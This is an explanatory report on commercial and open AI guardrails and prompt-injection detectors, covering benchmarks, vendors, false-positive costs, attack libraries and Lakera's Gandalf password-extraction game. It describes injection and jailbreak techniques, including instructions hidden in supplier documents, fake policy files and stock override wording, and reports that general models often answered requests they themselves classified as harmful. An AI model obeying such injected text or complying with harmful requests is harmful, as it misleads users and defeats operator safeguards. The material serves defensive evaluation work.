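A designer can reduce these misses by making the first stage oversensitive. Anthropic set its threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data, and accepted that a tenth of all traffic would need a second check. Lasso says only a small share of decisions needs RAPID, which is good for speed and cost, but security depends on how many attacks LEAP passes by itself.

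*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) criticizes cascades for fixing their routing rule before the input arrives, and proposes reasoning about each input to choose which detectors should examine it. This could send the supplier's odd handling note to a slower detector even though it contains no familiar attack wording. But the reasoning step can also make mistakes, and it takes extra time.

A company can estimate how many attacks the fast engine lets through by sending a random sample of passed messages to a judge later, when no customer is waiting. This would not stop the attacks it uncovered. hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* separates guardrails, which act immediately, from evaluators, which usually run afterwards and do not block anything.

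### Rules, classifiers and judges

These products combine three detection methods. A pattern or rule matches something a person has specified exactly, such as the format of a bank account number. A small classifier is trained on labelled examples. A judge model takes the text and a policy or set of categories as input and outputs its decision in words.

*What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, gives the times below for the first two methods and for small judges. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives the cost ratings for the same three. The time for the larger judge comes from Cloudflare.

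| Method | Typical time | Cost | Changing what it catches | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and rules | Under 5 ms | Negligible | Quick, if someone can specify the exact wording or format | Misses a paraphrase, or flags a listed word in an innocent sentence |
| Small trained classifiers | 15–50 ms | Low | Usually requires new labelled examples and retraining | Misses unfamiliar phrasing and disguised text |
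| Judge models | 25–150 ms for small ones, about 500 ms for Llama Guard 3 8B | Moderate, and higher for large models | Some accept a rewritten policy, while others have fixed categories | Delays the answer, and can mistake harmless text for an attack |

Splunk also lists a method between rules and classifiers that compares a message's meaning with the meanings of known bad examples. It takes 10 to 30 milliseconds and can catch a reworded jailbreak.

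F5's *Classifier-based vs. LLM-driven guardrails* (2026) makes the opposite case to Lasso's. F5 argues that classifiers depend on past examples and cannot reason about a user's intent or role, so they fall behind as attacks and company policies change. It adds that translating a complicated legal or business policy into fixed labels is often impractical. F5 sells guardrails that use language models, and Lasso now sells a fast engine that avoids running one on most requests, so each company stresses the weaknesses of the approach it sells less of. Both recommend combining a fast method for familiar threats with a judge for the rest.

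The contract tests support F5's view of quality. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of attacked and clean documents and 0.5 means guessing, the best trained guard scored 0.814, Haiku 0.982 and Opus 1.000. But a customer asking about a delivery may not want to wait several seconds for a verdict, as a law firm checking a contract can.

Judge models have their own weaknesses. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, explain that Cloudflare chose Llama Guard 3 over keyword lists because the lists ignore context and are easy to get round. They also warn that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date, so its categories for elections and defamation may miss recent events. Because a judge has to process the attacker's text, an attacker can try prompt injection on the judge as well as the assistant.

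A plain-language policy is easier to change than a classifier, but not every product that uses a language model as a judge lets customers write their own. F5 says that many products apply fixed policies written by the vendor. A shop that wants its own refund rule would need to check whether it can edit the policy.

### The rest of the market

Comparing vendors is difficult because their products do different jobs under similar names. Zeltser complains in *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (2026) that product categories overlap and that vendors name products after ambitions instead of capabilities. Agent Security Index listed 102 tools for securing AI agents in November 2026. It puts Cisco AI Defense and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS in a different category from the 17 tools it classes as guardrails, although Prisma AIRS also blocks hidden instructions and redacts private data.

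The table shows where eight of the larger competitors fit into the path of a request. Most of the descriptions come from Agent Security Index, and those for Cloudflare and F5 also draw on the companies' own pages.

| Product | Owner | Place in the request path | Published method or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Azure service for user prompts and documents, with tool responses in preview for some agents | Detects user attacks and attacks hidden in documents |
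| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | The application calls it, with models on Amazon's Bedrock service or elsewhere | Word and content filters, banned topics, prompt-attack detection, and checks for unsupported answers |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Google | The application calls it for prompts, answers and agent interactions | Checks for prompt attacks, data leaks, malicious links and harmful content |
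| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Cloudflare | In front of the whole application, as part of Cloudflare's web firewall | Parallel detectors, including Llama Guard 3, whose results feed the customer's firewall rules |
| Cisco AI Defense | Cisco | Around a company's agents while they run | Agent discovery, monitoring and policy enforcement |
| Prisma AIRS | Palo Alto Networks | Gateway for traffic between agents and MCP tools, and hooks into some AI products | Blocks hidden instructions in tool inputs and redacts private data from outputs |
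| F5 AI Guardrails (formerly CalypsoAI) | F5 | Prompts, answers and agent actions while the application runs | Language models that apply plain-language policies, combined with trained classifiers |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Employees' AI use, coding assistants and the company's own applications | Detection of prompt attacks and data leaks, and discovery of agents and MCP servers |

Only Cloudflare's description in the table identifies a model used in a detector. This information doesn't show which product works best, and Agent Security Index had no laboratory results for any tool as of early November.

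Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes a filter that sits in front of the application. It can stop a bad message before it reaches a shop's servers, and the shop does not have to change its code. But if the shop's application later fetches a supplier's product sheet from its own database, the sheet does not pass through the filter. A service that the application calls directly, such as Model Armor, can screen the sheet if a developer remembers to send it.

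Filtering at the edge has the advantage that Cloudflare can combine the prompt with other information about the visitor. An odd message is more suspicious if it comes from an internet address that has been probing the shop's login page. But the filter has to find the prompt inside the web request. If it does not recognise the format, it screens the whole request, and a customer's name in an unrelated field can set off the detector for personal data.

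Cloudflare also sells a filter, but places it in a proxy. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how the proxy screens both prompts and answers with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3.

The firewall also handles slow detectors differently from Lasso. It runs all its detectors at the same time, so the total delay depends on the slowest one, and it stops each analysis after two seconds. If Llama Guard has not finished by then, the firewall uses the results it has, so a request can go through without that check. Splunk recommends deciding separately for each kind of check whether a failure should block the request. It advises blocking the request if the check protects private data and letting it through if the check only adjusts tone.

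Larger companies bought the makers of several products in the table within a few months of one another. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, according to Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS*, which links to the buyer's announcement. F5 announced that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI on 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after Check Point announced the Lakera deal. CalypsoAI's old web address now leads to F5. SentinelOne has built Prompt Security into its Singularity security platform. Of the 102 tools in the November list, 28 had been acquired or belonged to a parent company.

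### LLM Guard and the end of maintenance

For some companies, the alternative to these products was LLM Guard, a free toolkit from Protect AI. It has 15 scanners for inputs and 20 for outputs, and customers run it on their own machines. The code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that the last release came out in May 2025 and that the code and detection models are no longer maintained.

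LLM Guard still installs, runs and returns verdicts, so a company that uses it may not notice its decline. Ben explains in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that nobody will fix security flaws in the toolkit, add the formats of new passwords and access keys, or retrain the models on new attacks. The underlying packages will keep changing, so the company will have to stay on old versions or make its own repairs to the toolkit.

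Ben, who works for the gateway vendor Grepture, recommends moving the checks from the application to a gateway. The best argument is coverage, since a library screens only the places where a developer has called it. The speed argument is weaker because it compares LLM Guard's model-based scanners, which take from 100 milliseconds to several seconds, with pattern checks on a gateway, which take a few milliseconds. Pattern checks would also be fast inside the application.

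Companies that want to keep the toolkit can download a community version, *llm guardrails maintained*, from PyPI. It supports Python 3.13 and 3.14, which the original does not, and adds a scanner with more than ten patterns. This fixes some of the compatibility problems, but keeping up with new attacks also requires retraining the detection models.

Cankurt recommends that new projects use NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI instead. NVIDIA and Red Hat support NeMo Guardrails. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a "rail" as any function that returns yes or no about a text, even one that only tests whether the text is longer than 100 characters. NeMo Guardrails is therefore a framework for running checks, and its users still have to choose good ones. According to Agent Security Index, Harvey announced on 8 September 2026, two months after LLM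 Guard's repository closed, that it was buying Guardrails AI.

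## How often guardrails catch attacks and flag harmless text

Many published scores for guardrails come from companies that sell them. For example, Guardrails AI publishes the AI Guardrails Index, which compares 24 systems and places the company's own products at the top of most categories. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, ran what they believe is the broadest comparison to date in *BELLS-O*, covering 33 systems from 17 developers.

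Some of the 33 systems are dedicated guardrails, such as Lakera Guard and LLM Guard. The others are general language models that the researchers gave one short instruction, to answer 1 if a text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The researchers measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, response time and cost. They report the four separately because a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks but adds three seconds to every message suits a different application from one that catches 90% and adds a tenth of a second.

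### The test material

| Task | Harmful items | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,100 | 300 |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 300 |
| Jailbreaks (four datasets) | 17,104 | 1,945 |
| Prompt injections (two datasets) | 462 | 1,766 |

The harmful requests cover 11 categories, from cyberattacks to self-harm. For most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the requests, took 40% from existing collections and generated the rest with a language model. In the first run, a small model from Mistral detected about 97% and led by a wide margin. This looked suspicious because another Mistral model had written the generated requests. The researchers had an unrelated model rephrase them, and the Mistral score fell to 94% while the other scores barely changed.

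The researchers built their own jailbreak dataset by disguising 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in nine ways each, which gave 6,406 usable prompts. A second dataset comes from BET, a tool that combines 148 small tricks into more elaborate disguises. Its 9,069 prompts all derive from only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. The other two jailbreak datasets and both injection datasets are existing public collections. All the tests use single texts, so they don't cover attacks spread over several messages or agents' tool calls.

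### Results

On plain harmful requests, the best dedicated guardrails did about as well as the best general models and answered faster. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open guardrail model, detected 94.9% of them, took 0.19 seconds per request and flagged none of the 300 harmless requests. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, took 0.72 seconds and flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests. Lakera Guard detected 89.6% but flagged 20.3% of the harmless requests, while no other system flagged more than 2.3%.

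The next table shows five of the 19 systems tested on jailbreaks and injections. PIGuard is a small open classifier for prompt injections, and the last three are general-purpose models from OpenAI.

| System | Jailbreaks detected | False positives, jailbreak datasets | Injections detected | False positives, injection datasets | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
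| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 66.2% | 2.3% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 46.0% | 1.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate in both tests. On injections, however, its lead over PIGuard is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and its false-positive rate is almost 50 times as high. On jailbreaks, the general models offer a much better balance between detection and false positives, but they are slower and more expensive. At these prices, checking a million prompts a day would cost about $1,050 with GPT-5.2 and $66 with PIGuard.

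Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak datasets, compared with 25.6% for version 4.5, but their detection rates differed by about a percentage point or less. When the researchers drew a harmful request as a picture made of keyboard characters, 17 of the 19 systems detected it less than half the time.

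### Should a harmless request in jailbreak wrapping count as harmless?

Lakera Guard's 81.9% depends heavily on the researchers' decision to count harmless requests as harmless even when they use a jailbreak technique, such as role-play or a code. The researchers label them this way because they want to know whether a system recognises harmful intent.

This is a reasonable test of a filter meant to stop misuse. If a customer of the furniture shop asks how to oil a bench but writes the question as a scene from a pirate film, the assistant can answer without breaking any rule. A filter that reacts only to the fictional framing will annoy this customer by flagging the question, and it may also miss a dangerous request framed in a way it doesn't recognize.

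But a company that buys a prompt-attack detector may want it to flag a jailbreak even when the question inside is harmless. As the first section explained, Check Point treats an attempt to override the developer's instructions as an attack, even if the user only wants limericks. Someone who puts a harmless question inside a known jailbreak may also be testing whether the jailbreak works before using it for something worse. Few ordinary customers write this way, so blocking these messages does the shop little harm.

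Lakera Guard's results for each type of wrapping help to settle how far each argument goes. They come from the researchers' own dataset.

| Wrapping | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake policy files and similar structured text | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Role-play, false authority and invented scenarios | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Words broken up with stray characters | 94.4% | 68.0% |
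| Codes and character substitutions | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| Request in the middle of a list of harmless questions and answers | 91.6% | 49.0% |
| Pictures made of keyboard characters | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Request at the end of such a list | 92.6% | 41.0% |
| Translation into less common languages | 83.2% | 20.2% |
| Nonsense text added at the end | 92.4% | 8.0% |

The case for flagging the wrapping is strongest in the first row, because a fake policy file that orders the model to drop its training is an attempt to override instructions, whatever question comes with it. The case is much weaker in the lower rows, since neither a harmless question in Scots Gaelic nor a list made up entirely of harmless questions is an attack. Lakera Guard flagged a fifth of the translated questions and over 40% of the lists. With about 100 harmless prompts per row, these figures could be off by up to ten points, but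 they would still be far too high for a live product.

Lakera Guard failed differently on pictures, flagging harmless ones as often as harmful ones, so its flags did not help the shop identify harmful requests. A likely reason is that, as Lakera warns in its manual, encoded images, long repeated strings and random text can set off the detectors because they resemble common parts of jailbreaks.

The 81.9% is also an average of three quite different numbers. Lakera Guard flagged 53.6% of the harmless prompts in the researchers' own dataset, 95.9% in BET and 96.2% in the public collection WildJailbreak. All 836 harmless BET prompts put the same sentence in many wrappers, so they show very little about how Lakera Guard reacts to different requests. The 53.6% is probably the more informative figure because it comes from 100 different requests.

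The two injection datasets instead count an attempt to take over the model as an attack even if what it requests is harmless. This suits dedicated detectors and penalises the general models, which were instructed to look only for harm. gpt-oss-120b detected only 44.5% of attacks in the dataset from the company deepset, which contains many such low-harm injections, and 93.9% in the other. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction written for injections might narrow the gap. The results therefore don't show that general models would be bad at recognising injections if instructed to look for them.

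### The policy that Lakera Guard ran on

The appendix to *BELLS-O* lists the tested product as "Lakera Guard (default policy)". This is the fallback policy described earlier, which according to Lakera's manual runs four kinds of detector at L4, the strictest setting. Waibl and colleagues don't give a sensitivity level, but unless their account had a different default, they tested the product in a configuration that Lakera advises against.

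Running Lakera Guard at its strictest setting with all four detectors on probably raised both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. The strictest setting catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, and any of the four detectors can flag a prompt. If a harmless prompt contained an email address or a link to a little-known website, the personal-data or link detector could flag it, and the benchmark would count this as a false jailbreak alarm. The harmful-content detector may likewise account for some of the jailbreaks that Lakera Guard caught.

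The result is still fair to publish because it shows how the product behaves for a developer who sends requests without setting anything up, but it doesn't show what a paying customer with a tuned policy would get. Settings matter for other products too. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts borderline verdicts as harmful. In the looser mode, it would have detected 82.3% of harmful requests instead of 94.9%.

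A fairer test would report Lakera Guard's results at all four sensitivity levels. This should not require extra runs, because a tester could use the detectors' confidence levels from one run to work out what each setting would have flagged. The results would give buyers the curve they need, which plots detection against false positives.

Compared with a run about six months earlier, Lakera Guard detected 7.8 percentage points more harmful answers, and its false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers think a vendor update is the most likely cause.

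### What changed since 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used an earlier, simpler version of this benchmark to compare five guardrails with six general models on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. The title refers to an old observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. All six general models beat all five guardrails on a combined score. GPT-4 came first and Lakera Guard eighth of eleven. The best guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with a careful prompt.

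Lakera Guard most likely caught about 78% of jailbreaks and 67% of plain harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of 10.1%. The main results table lists 77.8% as its detection rate and 66.5% as its "adversarial" detection rate, but these two headings seem to be swapped. A second table breaks down results on plain harmful requests by category, and Lakera Guard's average there is also 66.5%. The "adversarial" column shows 0.2% for LLM Guard, although according to the text it recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks and missed almost every plain harmful request.

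Some products scored poorly in the 2025 test because it included tasks they weren't built for. Meta's Prompt Guard is built to detect prompt attacks, not plain questions about things like making a weapon. It detected about 5% of such questions, so a company using it also needs a content filter, but this result doesn't measure how well it detects prompt attacks. *BELLS-O* runs each dedicated system only on the tests that match its main purpose, except Lakera Guard, which it runs on all of them.

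With this change and the addition of newer guardrails such as Qwen3Guard, the simple conclusion of 2025 no longer holds. Dedicated guardrails now match general models at detecting plain harmful content, general models are still better at telling harmful from harmless jailbreaks, and two dedicated detectors are the best at catching injections. Lakera Guard caught 66.5% of plain harmful requests in the first study and 89.6% in the second, but its false-positive rate doubled. The studies used different prompts and possibly different settings, so these differences may not reflect a change in the product.

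Mariaccia and colleagues found in 2025 that general models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. This supports using a separate filter, whichever kind does better, because even a second call to the same model, asking only whether the request is harmful, could stop some misuse.

### Unfamiliar data

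A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning patterns specific to that benchmark. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures the size of this effect. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained simple detectors that use a language model's internal activity.

Researchers usually train such a detector on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin compared this with a stricter method that leaves one whole dataset out of training and tests the detector on it. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, as in the contract tests in the previous section. Detectors built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. Across four language models, the usual method overstated the score by 0.080 to 0.165.

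This happens because each dataset has a recognisable style, which a detector can learn instead of learning what makes a text an attack. If all the office emails in the training data are harmless, a detector can learn that anything formatted as an email is safe and might then pass an injection that arrives in one. To show how easy this shortcut is, Fomin trained a second classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Datasets that contain only attacks or only harmless text make the shortcut easier, but they don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on five datasets that mix the two was still 12.5 points lower under the stricter method. Several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap.

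A vendor with broader training data may have a smaller gap than these research detectors, but finished products also do much worse outside their speciality. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guardrail models on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets and harmless text.

| Guardrail model | Average accuracy | Attacks missed | False positives |
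|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 49% | 6% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on harmful requests in *BELLS-O* but missed almost half of the attacks here. The results are compatible because many of the 13 datasets contain injections, and Qwen3Guard mainly filters harmful content. A company that relied on the *BELLS-O* result alone and used the model to screen supplier documents would be poorly protected against injections.

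*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several detector designs on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that none performed best in every case. Detectors built on transformers did best overall, but a simple model based on word counts did surprisingly well on a set of difficult injections. The paper also points out that a detector can score attacks higher than harmless prompts on average and still be useless in practice, because the threshold that catches the attacks also blocks too many customers. The paper recommends comparing detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that does this. It uses one threshold for all datasets, allows no duplicates between them, and leaves each dataset out of training in turn.

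### Legal contracts

Contracts are difficult for guardrails because they are full of legitimate instructions. A sentence that begins "notwithstanding any other provision" and gives an instruction is normal in a contract but would look odd in a chat. The contract study from the previous section, *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven open guards on 683 commercial contracts from a private collection and 510 from a public one. It did not test Lakera Guard or Lasso.

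At their default thresholds, four of the eleven guards flagged more than 60% of the clean private contracts, and the worst flagged 92.39%. Two of those four also flagged every contract in the public collection. Length is part of the reason, because the researchers cut each contract into pieces, of 512 tokens for most of the guards, and counted the whole contract as flagged if any piece was. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of pieces, and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of contracts with 40 pieces.

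PIGuard had a 0.3% false-positive rate on the *BELLS-O* injection datasets, but it flagged 8.6% of the private contracts and 12.0% of the public ones. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 31.3% of the instructions the researchers had planted in public contracts and 4.6% of those in private ones. For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple text patterns, which caught 22.2% and flagged almost no clean contracts. None of the eleven guards both caught more planted instructions and flagged fewer clean contracts than these patterns.

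Many of the guards were reacting to familiar wording. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 gave the planted instructions an average score of 0.04 out of 1. The same instructions averaged 0.94 when they followed a stock phrase about disregarding earlier instructions. Surrounding text caused other misses. An older guard from Protect AI flagged three of four chat-style attacks when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

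General models did better here. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the private ones and 5.0% of the public ones. Much of the improvement may be due to the prompt, which was written for this task. In *BELLS-O*, the general models were given only a question about harm.

### What the vendors claim

None of these studies includes Lasso Security. Waibl and colleagues could not reach two commercial guardrails during their evaluation, but do not name them. An independent test of Lasso may exist, but for now the public figures for its accuracy and speed come from the company.

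| Company | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera | About 0.1% false positives | The customer's own production data, at the end of a successful evaluation with a policy chosen for the application |
| Lakera | Below 0.5% false positives | What customers typically see at production scale, after calibration |
| Lakera | Under 150 ms | Typical requests over a connection that stays open |
| Lasso Security | Under 5 ms | The fast engine LEAP, in the company's own benchmarks |
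| Lasso Security | 99.8% accuracy in under 50 ms | The judge model that it promoted in March 2026, with no published test set |
| Lasso Security | 98.6% accuracy | Its home page in April 2026 |

Lakera gives a false-positive rate of 0.5% for customers in general and 0.1% for a typical successful evaluation, the latter in a guide for companies trying out the product. The two figures are consistent, since 0.1% is below 0.5%. Lakera adds that accuracy on a small or untuned setup is "not representative", which would apply to the *BELLS-O* result. The objection is fair, but it also means that outsiders cannot check its figures, because calibration uses each customer's own data and Lakera's help.

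Neither figure comes with a detection rate from the same customers, so a buyer should ask what share of attacks the same policy caught on the same traffic.

*BELLS-O* could not have confirmed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even with the right policy. It has only 300 harmless requests, and the researchers calculate that a system that flags none of them might still have a true false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. By the same method, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless requests and no false positives to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

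The speed claims are closer to the independent result. Waibl and colleagues measured an average of 210 milliseconds for Lakera Guard, which is slower than 150 milliseconds, but their figure includes network time from a single server in the United States. A customer near one of Lakera's data centres could well get a faster response.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a large retailer's assistant receives a million messages a day, and 1,000 of them are attacks. The table shows the results for this traffic, first using the injection results from *BELLS-O* and then using Lakera's two false-positive figures. The Lakera calculations generously assume that detection stays at 95.6%.

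| Guardrail and rates | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard in *BELLS-O*: 95.6% detection, 14.4% false positives | 956 | 143,856 | 1 in 151 |
| Lakera Guard at 0.5% false positives | 956 | 4,995 | 1 in 6 |
| Lakera Guard at 0.1% false positives | 956 | 999 | About half |
| PIGuard in *BELLS-O*: 92.1% detection, 0.3% false positives | 921 | 2,997 | 1 in 4 |

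If staff took 30 seconds to check each flag, the false alarms in the first row would take almost 1,200 hours a day, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking those in the second row would take about five people, and those in the third would take one.

Detection would probably fall below 95.6% with a more lenient policy, but Lakera doesn't publish by how much. If it dropped to 80%, the guardrail would flag 800 attacks a day and miss 200 instead of 44. At a 0.5% false positive rate, one flag in seven would still be a real attack, so the workload would hardly change.

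A false positive rate that seems unobtrusive in a chatbot could often interrupt an agent, because the guardrail checks every step of the agent's task. If each check has a 0.5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a task with 20 checks has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

The first and last rows of the table need great caution, because a benchmark's false-positive rate is the share of its own harmless examples that a system flags, and those examples are not a sample of any company's customer messages. The 81.9% rate for jailbreaks is the clearest example. If one in every thousand harmless messages to the retailer were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, that rate would produce about 820 false alarms a day, compared with 818,000 if it were applied to all the traffic. The 20.3% rate on plain requests is more worrying, because those are everyday questions on many subjects.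 But they still don't resemble a stream of messages about late deliveries, and that rate was also measured under the strict default policy.

A company can measure its own false-positive rate with a trial in which the guardrail blocks nothing, but missed attacks are much harder to find. In the second row of the table, 44 attacks a day get through among 994,000 harmless messages, so a random sample of 10,000 passed messages would contain fewer than one attack on average.

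Some companies can't read samples because they have promised customers that no employee will see their messages. Faulkner and colleagues tested whether another model could do the checking. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples and asked it to decide whether each of a guardrail's verdicts was correct. For Granite Guardian, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who trusted every verdict. For the stronger Qwen3Guard, the gain was only about 9 percentage points, and the check helped on just 6 of the 13 datasets. To measure detection with any confidence, a company still has to test its guardrail on a large and varied set of known attacks.

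## How attack libraries are built and used to train detectors

An attack library is a labelled, regularly extended collection of attack prompts and techniques. Guardrail vendors use their libraries to train detectors and to test customers' applications. Each attack prompt is called a payload, and many payloads can share one technique.

### What an entry contains

Formats differ, but a useful entry has roughly these fields. The example uses the furniture supplier who hides an instruction in a product sheet.

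| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the attacker wants to happen | The shop's assistant recommends the supplier's bench |
| Technique | How the text tries to persuade the model | It poses as an instruction from the shop's developers |
| Payload | The exact text | One sentence in the product sheet |
| Language | The language of the text | German |
| Channel | Where the text enters the application | A retrieved document |
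| Threat label | The kind of threat | Indirect prompt injection |
| Expected safe behaviour | What a secure application would do | Describe the bench accurately without favouring it |

A tester can recombine objectives and techniques when a library stores them in separate fields. For example, the same false claim of authority could accompany a request for a refund or for another customer's address. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025) makes the same division, but uses "payload" for what the attacker wants the model to do and "trigger" for the technique. The payload counts that two libraries advertise may therefore refer to different things.

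Each entry needs to record the expected safe behaviour because a successful attack can produce a polite answer. If an attack makes a shop's assistant recommend a supplier's bench, the wording of the recommendation doesn't show that anything went wrong. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) store each attack in a "threat snapshot", along with everything the model receives at that moment, a rule for inserting the attack, and a function that scores the output from 0 to 1. Such entries take more work to write, but the attack text alone can be impossible to score, because an attack on a coding assistant may make no sense in a shop's assistant.

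### Where the attacks come from

Check Point says its database combines public sources, data from developers, the work of its own red team and new research. It says the database holds tens of millions of "attack data points" and grows by roughly 100,000 a day, which would add about 36 million a year. The company does not define a data point or say how many are near-copies of one another.

Public datasets are the cheapest source of attack prompts. Check Point's *Evaluation Datasets* suggests six for customers who want to test the product. Four contain prompt attacks and range in size from 79 to 45,731 prompts.

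Paid researchers supply far fewer attacks, but someone checks each one. 0DIN runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Its *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* reports hundreds of submissions a month, some of which become probes in a scanner that has more than 450 of them.

Customer traffic shows what attackers try against real applications and what ordinary users write. Check Point adapts its hosted detectors to requests that a customer reports as misclassified. But customers notice false alarms more easily than missed attacks, and a vendor that mainly collected flagged requests would mostly gather attacks its guardrail already recognised.

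Vendors can also generate attacks automatically. Lasso (2025) says it uses autonomous agents with simulated malicious intent to find new techniques, and that its collection does not depend on public datasets. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes how to renew a test set by running existing attack programs against a few development models, pooling the resulting prompts, and selecting a small subset that works well. Pfister and colleagues caution that automated attacks tend to be less varied than human ones and are harder to label correctly.

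Public games attract many human attackers without paying them, and Lakera's Gandalf is the best-documented example.

### Gandalf

In the game Gandalf, a language model has a secret password in its system prompt, and the player tries to get the model to reveal it. A player who enters the correct password moves on to a level with stronger defences. Gandalf went online in May 2023. By the time of the 2025 paper, more than a million players had sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses.

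Researchers usually need a person or a judge model to label whether an attack succeeded, but in the password game a correct guess is good evidence that it did. That evidence applies to the player's whole attempt at a level rather than to a single prompt, because a player can piece the password together from several replies.

Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game from 1 October to 7 November 2024. They assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a chatbot that discusses only wizards, and a tool that summarises text. The summariser imitates indirect injection because it receives the player's words as a document to process. Players first faced an undefended model and then one with a short instruction to protect the password. They then faced three stronger defences in random order, and finally a level that combined those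 three.

The released dataset has 279,675 prompts, of which 246,401 are distinct. The researchers sorted attacks into nine overlapping technique categories, such as persuasion, disguising the output and asking for partial information. They labelled 100 to 200 prompts by hand for each category and trained a simple classifier to label other prompts. Players often send many small variations of one idea, so the researchers also released a set of about 36,000 prompts containing only each player's last attempt at each level.

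### Security against usability in Gandalf

The paper's threat model, D-SEC, has three parties: a developer, attackers and legitimate users. It counts sessions instead of single prompts, since an attacker who fails can learn from the reply and try again. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed. Usability is the share of legitimate users whose sessions the defence never blocks. The developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for usability and tries to maximise

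(1 − λ) × security + λ × usability.

The researchers applied this formula to two ways of combining the three stronger defences. A strict rule, which blocks a prompt if any of the three flags it, stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of a set of harmless but borderline prompts. A lenient rule, which blocks a prompt only if all three flag it, stopped 15% of attacks and let through 99% of the harmless prompts. At λ = 0.25, the strict rule scored 0.81 and the lenient rule 0.36. At λ = 0.75, the strict rule scored 0.68, the lenient rule 0.78 and a mixed rule 0.85. A bank and a furniture shop could therefore reasonably combine the same defences in different ways.

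The next table shows the results for the general chatbot with GPT-4o-mini. The ordinary prompts are 1,000 requests from a public chat dataset. The borderline prompts are 60 harmless requests that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks, such as a question about protecting a password.

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 38% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
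| Word filter | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Second model as checker | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
| All combined | 100% | 2.2% | 32.2% |

The combined defence seems to block very few ordinary prompts but blocks nearly a third of the borderline ones. The borderline figures are uncertain because there were so few prompts. The table isn't a general ranking of the defences, since the researchers put more work into the long instruction than into the checker. Only players who had beaten every earlier level faced the combined defence.

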